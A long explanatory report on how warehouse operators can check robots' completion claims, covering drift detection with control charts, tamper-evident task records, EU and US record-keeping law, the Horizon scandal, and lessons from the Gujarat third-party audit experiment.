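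A weekly test of 20 arms, at 10 minutes per arm, would take a little over three hours of robot time, and the operator could plot the deviations on a CUSUM chart. The tests would need to be run at similar temperatures because steel arms expand as they warm. At the rate given in API Metrology's *Industrial Robot Calibration Services*, a 30°C rise adds 0.72 mm to a reach of 2 metres, which exceeds the tolerance for arc welding. API sells calibration, but the expansion rate is a basic physical property of steel.

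Monitoring only a robot's joint data would be cheaper than using cameras, but it is uncertain how well those data reflect the robot's accuracy. *Building a Digital Twin for Robot Workcell Prognostics and Health Management* (Kibira, Shao and Weiss, 2021) explains that errors in all the joints and the tool add up at the tool's tip. It also reports that data on degraded robots are scarce and often unlabelled, and that sensor readings are hard to relate to failures in a real factory. A rise in motor current is therefore a reason to measure the tool's position, but can't replace that measurement. NIST has also worked on a cheaper way to measure. *Assessment of a Novel Position Verification Sensor* (Weiss and Kaplan, 2021) reports preliminary results for a sensor meant to find which part of a workstation has lost accuracy.

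### Faults that a baseline can hide

A robot that was wrong during the reference period will look normal as long as it stays wrong in the same way. The robot that leaves totes for R-14 at R-15 may have a steady cycle time, motor current and retry rate. According to API, a worn robot arm may return to the same wrong position every time, so its controller has no sign of a problem. Only physical checks during the reference period can prevent such a fault from becoming part of the baseline.

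A moving baseline can hide slow drift. Some operators might compare each day with the previous 30 days to keep the baseline current. Suppose a robot slows by 0.04 seconds a day. Its time today is then only about 0.6 seconds above the 30-day average, or 0.16 standard deviations. A control chart would raise an alarm about once in 330 tasks, instead of once in 370 with no drift, and nobody would notice the difference. After a year, the robot would be almost 15 seconds slower than at the start. Against a fixed baseline, the same drift reaches one standard deviation by day 100, when even a control chart would need only 44 tasks on average to raise an alarm. A moving baseline can help spot sudden changes, but the operator should keep a fixed one as well.

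A third problem is taking the reference at the wrong time. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, a preprint of August 2026, warns that taking it while a machine is still starting up can silently disable a check and leave a record that appears to be in order.

For example, a cold robot's motor current might average 6 amperes in its first 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1. Limits set three standard deviations either side of that average would be 3 and 9 amperes. Once warm, the motor draws 5 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a worn gearbox then raises the current to 6 amperes, the increase is five standard deviations for a warm motor, but the chart would still record a pass for every task because 6 amperes is in the middle of the limits.

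The operator can test for this by creating a known deviation, such as extra weight in a tote, and checking whether the chart flags it. If every reading lies close to the centre line, the chart's limits are probably too wide.

### The Independent Conformance Monitor

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) specifies a component, the Independent Conformance Monitor, that would produce evidence of how a robot behaved. The paper lists eleven requirements, each with a test that a third party can carry out, and links them to European law or to physical limits. The preprint has not gone through peer review and offers no empirical validation, so its arguments may be sound, but they are not evidence that such a monitor works in a factory.

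Besides the warning about start-up, it derives two limits on what monitoring can do. One is response time, because the monitor is too slow to be part of any loop that has to react to events. If the CUSUM chart needs ten tasks on average to detect a change, the robot may already have misplaced several totes by then. A person in the robot's path needs protection within a fraction of a second, so a baseline can't replace a safety system.

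Calibration also limits how small a deviation a check can detect, however many readings the operator averages. A constant offset cancels out in a comparison with the past only if it stays constant. If someone recalibrates an external camera between the reference period and today, and each calibration can be off by 1 mm, an apparent change of 0.5 mm in the position of a robot's tool could come entirely from the camera. The operator should therefore measure a fixed object, such as a steel block bolted to the floor, on both occasions and see whether it appears to have moved.

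### Legitimate changes and resets

A baseline can become out of date when a robot's work changes. Landau (2026), in *What Does It Actually Take to Trust a Robot in Production?*, reports a discussion with engineers from two robotics companies. Wojtek Jivurski of Nomagic said that performance drops when winter arrives and the warehouse starts to handle bulky puffer jackets. Nomagic separates its results by item category, such as fashion and general merchandise, to find weak areas that an overall figure would hide. An engineer from Addverb Robotics added that the cause is often not the model, because customers change their workflows or add production lines. The discussion includes no failure rates, and Landau's company sells data tools to robot makers.

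The jackets also show that a change in a robot's behaviour can have a legitimate cause and still be a problem. A new product explains why the robot drops more items, but the drops are still failures. The operator should accept a new baseline only if the results are also acceptable.

Resetting a baseline stops the alarm, which makes it tempting for anyone who has to deal with alarms. A written rule could contain these conditions:

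- A reset needs a specific cause, such as a replaced part, a software update or a new type of product. An unexplained alarm is not a cause.
- The operator approves it. The vendor can request a reset but can't make one.
- The reset covers only the affected groups. New jackets don't justify a new baseline for boxed toys.
- The operator checks a fresh random sample of results before accepting the new baseline.
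- The operator keeps the original baseline and compares each new one with it. If four updates each add 2 seconds to a task, every step may seem acceptable, but the total is 8 seconds.

Until the new baseline is ready, the robot has no reliable alarm, so the operator must check more of its tasks by hand. At 100 tasks a day, collecting 1,000 reference tasks takes ten days. If the vendor updates the software every week, the robot will almost never have a current baseline. In that case it may be better to keep the old baseline and investigate each difference from it.

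After a repair, a CUSUM chart can start with its sums at half the limit instead of zero. If the repair failed, this head start shortens the average delay before an alarm from 10.38 observations to 6.35 for a shift of one standard deviation, according to SigmaXL. It also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, with one per 430 observations instead of one per 465.

### Responding to alarms, and comparing robots with each other

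An alarm justifies checking the robot's recent results, but not rejecting its completion claims. Suppose one of the 20 robots develops a fault each month. With the plain control chart on one signal, the operator would get about 160 false alarms a month, so fewer than 1% of alarms would come from a fault. With the CUSUM limit at 8, there would be about six false alarms a month, and roughly one alarm in seven would be real. If checks of the recent results find failures, the operator has grounds to stop the robot and examine its earlier tasks, back to the estimated start of the change.

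The absence of an alarm suggests only that the signals on the chart have not shifted by an amount that the chart would soon detect. If the operator verified the results in the reference period, it is also some reason to think that the robot still works as well as it did then. But a robot that picks brass hinges instead of steel ones, from a box of the same size and weight, may still show a normal cycle time and motor current. Random physical checks are therefore necessary even when the charts show no alarm.

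Comparing each robot with the rest of the fleet can reveal some faults that its own baseline hides. For each day and task group, the operator subtracts the fleet's median from the robot's figure. Suppose the fleet's median cycle time rises from 40 to 44 seconds with the winter jackets, while one robot's rises from 40 to 48. The jackets probably account for 4 seconds of that robot's 8-second slowdown, because the fleet's median rose by the same amount, but the other 4 need an explanation.

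A fleet comparison has its own blind spot. If an update makes every robot release totes too early, they will all still agree with each other. Robots may also differ for harmless reasons, such as age or a longer route. The two comparisons are most useful together:

| | Similar to the fleet | Different from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to its own baseline** | No visible change, though all the robots could share an old fault | A long-standing difference, perhaps a robot that was wrong from the start |
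| **Different from its own baseline** | A shared cause, such as new products, a software update or a map change | A likely problem with this robot or its part of the site |

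## Keeping records an outsider can rely on, and what the law requires

Spot checks and charts help an operator while the goods are still in the building. Suppose a shop complains in March that a case of hinges it ordered in January never arrived. The tote has since carried dozens of other orders, so nobody can inspect the result now. The shop has only the operator's records, and it will want to know whether they belong to its order and whether anyone has edited them.

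### The evidence file for one task

The operator can answer both questions more easily if it keeps one file per task. This invented example covers the tote of hinges:

| Item | Content (illustration) | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Order 58113: bring tote T-204 from R-14 to station 3, issued at 09:12:04 | To match the result to the right request |
| End-state condition | Version 4: tote at station 3, one sealed case of hinges inside, no crushed corners | To know what counted as done on that day |
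| Robot log | All messages from 09:12 to 09:16, including FINISHED at 09:15:40 | To trace the cause if something went wrong |
| Independent measurement | Conveyor scale: 6,140 g, against 6,150 g expected; photograph 3391; scale passed its test that morning | To check the result without relying on the robot |
| Interventions | Floor staff recorded none; the vendor's remote-driving record shows none | To know whether the robot did the work alone |
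| Software version | Robot, fleet control, map and AI judge | To connect the result with an update |
| Clock source | Site time server; the robot's clock was 0.8 seconds slow at 06:00 | To put events from different machines in order |
| Custody | Operator's server wrote the file at 09:17; vendor can read it but not edit it; a named employee exported it on 3 March | To know who could have changed it |

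The file should contain the evidence as well as the verdict. If it records only that an AI judge passed a tote, nobody can later check whether the judgement was right. Repeating the judgement requires the photograph, the question, the model version and its settings, and even then the model might answer differently.

An empty entry under interventions could mean that staff watched for interventions and saw none, or that nobody was keeping track. The file should show which. The contract should give the operator access to the vendor's remote-driving record.

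Storage is a minor obstacle. Two 2 MB photographs per task, at 2,000 tasks a day, take up 8 GB a day, or about 3 TB a year. Privacy may be a bigger problem if the pictures show workers, so it helps to aim the cameras at the totes and away from faces.

### RegenHarness: joining the records of one inspection

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts of such a file can refer to each other. It describes robot control software and a test in which a four-legged robot was asked aloud to check a storage area. The robot walked there, took eight photographs while turning in stages, and passed them to an AI model, which reported that boxes were blocking a passage. The software sent four pictures and a report to a group chat, and the robot then walked back and spoke the result. The mission took about 260 seconds. The site was an office storage area, although Wang and colleagues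 call the test a warehouse inspection.

Two devices join the records. An identifier is a number that appears in every record of the same mission. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change. The links work as follows:

1. The final spoken result carries the same task identifier as the record of the robot's actions.
2. The mission record holds a checksum of the transcribed request, which matches the transcript.
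3. Navigation receipts point to the recordings of the outward and return journeys.
4. Each photograph has a capture time and a checksum, and all eight checksums match the saved files.
5. The chat service's acknowledgements show that it accepted the pictures and the text.

An outsider needs both an identifier and a checksum to rely on a photograph. The identifier shows which mission the photograph belongs to, so an unaltered one from last week's mission would be noticed, but the checksum is needed to detect a different photograph filed under the same number.

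The system also ties each verdict to a particular attempt, so nobody can use proof that the robot arrived on an earlier trip to certify a later trip to a different place. It keeps evidence that failed a check, and it adds corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. A warehouse could adopt all of these practices.

In a separate test, the robot had to walk a circuit of about 19 metres and return to its starting point. It began 0.23 metres from the goal, already within the permitted 0.40 metres, so a record of its final position could not show whether it had finished the circuit or never moved. The recorded route could show this, because it took the robot up to 6.2 metres away. The same problem would arise with a robot that patrols a warehouse or counts stock and then returns to its charger.

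The inspection is a good example of record-keeping but not of independent measurement. The robot and its application produced nearly all of the records, including the robot's distances of 0.11 and 0.17 metres from its two targets. Wang and colleagues state that these distances are not external measurements. They built the system themselves and published no comparison with a system without these links. They also didn't design it to withstand compromised sensors or malicious hardware.

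### How to show that nobody changed a record

A checksum gives little protection if the same person can edit both it and the photograph. Stronger protection starts with a cryptographic hash, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's code from the record's contents together with the code of the record before it:

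code of record *n* = *H*(contents of record *n*, code of record *n* − 1)

Here *H* is the hash function. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Contents | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tote T-203, 5,870 g | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tote T-204, 6,140 g | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | Tote T-205, 4,415 g | a90b | 3f62 |

If someone changes the weight of T-204, the code of record 2 changes to, say, d417. Record 3 still contains a90b, so the chain no longer fits together. But a person with control of the whole chain could recalculate every later code and hide the change. The operator can make that harder in stages:

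1. Its server adds each new record to the chain as soon as the measurement arrives.
2. The server signs the latest code with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An outsider who changed the records could not produce a valid signature, but the operator still could.
3. The server sends the latest code to an outside time-stamping service. The service returns a signed statement that it received this code at a certain time. It never sees the records themselves. The operator can no longer rewrite earlier records without contradicting the statement.
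4. The server sends copies of the codes and time stamps, and preferably of the records, to someone who has no reason to help the operator, such as the customer or an archive company. The operator must not be able to delete these copies.

The outside copy also protects against a simpler trick, deleting the most recent records. If someone deletes the last 50, the remaining chain still fits together, and only a later code stored elsewhere would show that there had been more.

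The longer the interval between time stamps, the more records the operator could rewrite. If 20 robots do 2,000 tasks spread evenly over a day and the server requests a stamp every hour, the operator could rewrite the records of up to about 83 tasks before the next stamp fixes them. A stamp every minute would reduce that to one or two.

A hash tree lets the operator give a customer proof about its own order without revealing other customers' records. The software combines the codes of the day's records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. It then has that code time-stamped. To prove that one record was among 2,000, the operator supplies that record and at most 11 other codes. The customer uses these to recalculate the final code and compares it with the stamped one.

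### An intact record can still be false

All of these methods can show whether a record has changed since someone recorded its code, but not whether the record was true. If a robot logs a tote at the wrong rack, the chain will preserve the wrong location, and a time stamp will prove only that the entry existed by a certain time.

A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as a fall that no sensor detected. Missing tasks are easier to find if the warehouse management system numbers orders consecutively before robots receive them, because a missing evidence file then leaves a gap in the sequence.

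Time stamps are more useful when they fix something before the parties know the result. An operator could stamp the end-state condition before a trial begins, which would show that nobody loosened the wording after seeing the failures. It could also stamp an inspector's blind count before revealing the expected quantity. If someone later changed the count from 11 to 12, the code would no longer match. The count could still be wrong, but a matching code would show that nobody had changed it after seeing the robot's claim.

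### Event recorders for robots

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to depend on whatever other systems happened to save. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed an equivalent for robots. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out what the robot did and why. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and others proposed a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots, meaning robots that interact with people, such as companion robots and toys.

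In a warehouse, the vendor's next update could not overwrite data on a separate recorder, and that data might survive an accident that destroyed the robot's main computer. If the recorder could only add entries, changing earlier ones would also be difficult.

A recorder that only copies the controller's messages will also copy its errors. One with its own accelerometer could show that the robot hit something, even if the controller logged a normal journey. Neither recorder would prove that the hinges were in the tote. The Independent Conformance Monitor is a related proposal.

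### The EU Machinery Regulation: logs for safety

The legal duties to keep robot records mostly concern safety. In Europe, the main ones are in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its design requirements bind manufacturers, including companies such as Amazon that build robots for their own use.

Annex III of the Regulation contains four duties that affect records:

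- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and be able to provide this information at any time.
- It must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. A similar duty covers hardware that gives access to critical software.
- Its control system must enable a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.
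- If the machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work with varying levels of autonomy, it must also be possible to record data on how its software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions. This data must be kept for one year.

"Intervention" means something different in the Regulation than in a count of completed tasks. The duty to collect evidence refers to interventions in software and hardware, and the Regulation does not define the term more broadly. The tracing log would probably record a technician changing a speed limit, but probably not a worker pushing a jammed tote onto the forks.

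The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. The term seems to cover a robot that keeps learning on site. Lawyers could argue over whether it also covers a learned policy that the vendor trains in advance and changes only in updates.

Both the five-year log and the one-year data are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate, on a reasoned request from a national authority, that the machine conforms to Annex III. Inspectors can use these records to find out which safety software a robot was running when it hit someone. These duties give customers no right to see the log, and they do not require a manufacturer to record whether a tote reached the right station.

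Industry bodies tried to delay part of this. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) presents their joint appeal from January. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives wanted the tracing log and the protection against corruption to become mandatory only on 11 December 2027, together with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The law that amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 did not include that delay, and EUROGIP's later summary, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date.

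### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

That amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Until then, a robot with a high-risk AI system could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and all the high-risk rules in the AI Act.

The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, chiefly those on classification and on amendments to other laws. The detailed duties will come through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements to that regulation's Annex III that reflect the AI Act's, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

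Two of the requirements to be carried over concern logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The list does not include Article 26, which places a similar six-month duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. Unless the Commission goes further than it has to, a warehouse operator may therefore have no equivalent duty for its robots' logs. Until the new requirements apply, the only logging duties for machinery are those in the Machinery Regulation.

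The Omnibus also affects the AI models that check a robot's work. An AI system used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component. A judge that looks for a case of hinges in a tote would normally fit this description. But a system does count if its failure would endanger health or safety. A judge that checks whether a car's brake bolts are in place could well be a safety component, even if the factory regards it as quality control.

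The Omnibus's amendments to the Machinery Regulation also apply in Northern Ireland, though the rest of the Omnibus does not, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

### Product liability: when a manufacturer withholds evidence

A different law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), governs liability when a defective robot injures someone. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, so the procedure may differ somewhat between countries.

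The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure. Articles 9 and 10 of the Directive try to correct this:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the claimant's request, the court requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
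3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
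6. The defendant can present evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a robot arm strikes a worker, and the manufacturer has the arm's force readings but refuses to hand them over. Under EU law, the court would then start from the presumption that the arm was defective. A manufacturer that never collected the readings would not breach the duty to disclose evidence, which covers only evidence at its disposal. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* is therefore too broad when it says that EU law attaches a defined consequence to the absence of evidence. A claimant might argue that failing to log the readings breached a safety requirement, but a court would have to decide whether that requirement was meant to prevent the injury.

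The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for only one year, but an injured person generally has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A manufacturer that deletes the data as soon as the law allows may lose evidence that would have showed its robot was not at fault. It would be sensible to make a separate copy after any accident and keep it until the time for claims has passed.

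The Directive doesn't help a shop whose delivery is missing hinges. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the law as covering damage to natural persons, not companies, and excluding property used only for professional purposes. A dispute about an incomplete delivery would normally depend on the contract, so the operator has to agree with the vendor in advance which task records each side keeps, for how long, and who may see them. The minimum retention period should be longer than the time customers have to complain.

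### US workplace rules

The United States has no federal workplace safety standard for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, including those on machine guards and cutting power before maintenance. Where no specific standard applies, employers still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Some states run their own workplace safety programmes, which may have stricter requirements.

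Federal record-keeping rules cover injuries and safety procedures. Most employers with more than ten workers must record work-related injuries that need more than first aid and keep those records for five years. They must report a death within 8 hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. They must inspect their procedures for isolating machines from power at least once a year and certify each inspection. None of these rules requires an employer to keep a robot's task log or to check whether the tasks it reports as complete were done.

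However, OSHA can ask for an employer's existing records during an investigation, and a lawsuit creates a further duty to preserve records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if electronic information that a party should have kept for expected litigation is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be replaced. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that it was unfavourable to that party. An operator should therefore suspend automatic deletion as soon as it expects a lawsuit.

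### Horizon: the cost of presuming that a computer is right

The Post Office in Britain introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Subpostmasters were usually self-employed people running small shops. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, many for theft or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000.

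In a 2019 civil judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could make branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

English law had made such cases harder to defend. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this rule served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Criminal courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so a subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault in a system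 that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

A hash chain would not have prevented the false shortfalls, because it would have preserved them like any other entry. It might have exposed some remote changes, but only if Fujitsu's staff had been unable to add to the chain. The subpostmasters needed a list of known bugs, a record of who had access, and evidence from outside Horizon.

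A warehouse could repeat this on a small scale. Suppose a robot logs 12 boxes as placed in a bin but has dropped one behind the shelf, and a worker later counts 11. If the manager presumes the log is right, the worker appears to have stolen a box. An operator can reduce this risk by forbidding discipline based only on a completion claim. Its contract with the vendor can also state that neither side has to accept the robot's log as correct, and that whoever relies on the log must produce the known faults, software changes and remote access records for that period, along with any independent measurement of the result.

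## Commissioning an external audit, and what it can miss

Even if a contract says that a robot's log is not proof, the customer still has to decide whose records to believe. The operator measures the results and bills for them, and the vendor wants its contract renewed, so both have a financial interest in reporting success. In an external audit, an organization independent of both examines the robot, its results and its records. The audit's value depends mainly on who pays the auditor, whether the site knows the date in advance, and what the auditor is allowed to examine.

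### Certificates, tests and audits

A vendor that advertises an "independently tested" robot could mean any of four things:

| Assessment | What the outside body examines | What it can conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification | A design, a sample product or the manufacturer's quality system | That the product type met a published standard, often one about safety | Whether a particular robot finishes its tasks |
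| Laboratory test | One robot doing set tasks under controlled conditions | How that robot and software version performed on those tasks | How it copes with a site's own goods, lighting and staff |
| Site acceptance test | The installed robot doing agreed tasks before the operator accepts it | Whether the installation met the contract at handover | Whether it still does six months later |
| Audit of live work | A random sample of ordinary finished tasks | What share of completion claims was true in that period, within a margin | Other periods, excluded tasks and harm that nobody measured |

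Only an audit of live work checks ordinary completion claims directly. An acceptance test comes close, but its results can mislead if the goods aren't representative. Nieves compares robot demonstrations to a factory study done on "golden samples", specially chosen parts that are a poor guide to what the line produces over a full quarter. An acceptance test has the same problem if the vendor chooses the boxes. The operator can avoid this by drawing them at random from last month's orders.

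### An audit in order

Suppose a customer of the invented warehouse with 20 robots asks for an audit of May's deliveries. The work could go like this:

1. **Question and scope.** The parties agree on one question, such as what share of the completions reported in May met version 4 of the end-state condition. They also write down every exclusion, since leaving out the night shift could hide the worst work.
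2. **Competence and payment.** The auditor shows that it can judge the result, for instance by scoring 100 totes whose contents someone else has recorded. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, is a good sign but doesn't prove any knowledge of robots. The parties pay a fixed fee in advance.
3. **Access.** The contract lets the auditor enter the site soon after arriving and copy the order list, the robots' messages and the records of remote driving and repairs.
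4. **Selection.** The auditor draws the dates and the tasks at random and tells neither the operator nor the vendor beforehand.
5. **Measurement.** Inspectors open the totes without knowing what the robots reported. They bring their own scale, or test the operator's scale with their own weights.
6. **Comparison.** A colleague matches each result to the robot's claim by order number and counts the true claims, the false ones and the undetermined cases.
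7. **Report.** Operator and vendor may point out factual errors but can't change a verdict. The report gives the raw counts, the software versions, any refusal of access, and who paid.
8. **Correction and repeat.** The vendor fixes the cause of the failures, and the auditor draws a new sample. Checking the old totes again would show only that somebody had corrected those totes.

Payment and selection are the easiest steps to weaken without anyone noticing. Economists have tested how much they matter, though in pollution audits.

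### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

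*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for an audit by a private firm. The researchers chose 233 at random for new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

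1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the findings.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

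Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, where auditors didn't know they might be checked. The researchers could then compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules. In the table, "dust" means suspended particulate matter from boiler chimneys.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors put within the legal limit, beyond the share found by repeat checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
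| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were above the limit, but repeat checks found 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors choosing the new scheme can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more lenient with the plants that paid them.

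About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30), while the fall in air pollution (0.05) could easily be chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or ordered a plant's power cut off in under 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

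The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, says that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, but the original article gives weaker support for the claim about air.

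The experiment tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated the checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

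Gujarat kept the main ideas. Its regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. India's national rules of August 2025 are less clear. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students published by Law and Other Things, describes random assignment of projects. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

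The students also point out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. A robot contract can specify whose finding prevails and which customers may read the report.

### What carries over to robots

The conflict of interest carries over most directly. A vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor is in the same position as the plants under the old rules. If the operator hires the auditor to check the vendor, the auditor is under less pressure to report favorably, because the operator usually wants to learn about failures. That pressure returns when the operator wants to show its own customers a good result.

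A single warehouse has no central pool of money to pay auditors, but the parties can imitate one. Each party names auditors it would accept, and together they draw one by lot and pay the fee into an account that neither controls. The auditor does no other work for either side. A second body then repeats a random fifth of the checks, or 80 in an audit of 400 tasks.

A chimney stays in place, so a repeat reading ten days later is still useful, but a tote may leave within the hour. The second inspector therefore has to follow within minutes, or work from photographs and weights saved from the first inspection.

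Robots also make it easier to test an auditor with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In a warehouse, a trusted employee could put wrong items in ten totes, record which ones, and correct the totes before dispatch. An auditor who detects 90% of faults would report at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one who invented the results would probably report none.

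Audit results that vary too little are also a warning sign. Suppose a contract requires 99% of claims to be true, and ten successive audits of 400 claims each find three or four false ones, so each narrowly passes. If 1% of all claims were false, a single audit would find three or four about 39% of the time, but ten in a row would do so less than once in 10,000 tries.

Two other differences limit the comparison. Gujarat's auditors and repeat checkers used the same standard procedures, whereas each warehouse has to write its own end-state conditions. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's power disconnected, but a robot audit carries no penalty unless the contract includes one, such as a refund for false claims or the right to stop using the robot. The 80% reduction is good evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but robot audits may not achieve the same reduction.

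### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from industrial silicone that did not meet the required quality standards. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to audit its quality system for European certification. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

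Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient with PIP implants, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 after PIP became insolvent. According to her account in the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times from 1998 to 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

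The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a press release on the ruling, gives the main points:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records.
- If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
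- The body's work was meant to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim damages from it.

The second duty is weaker than it may appear because an auditor that never looks at invoices or products is less likely to come across the evidence that would trigger it.

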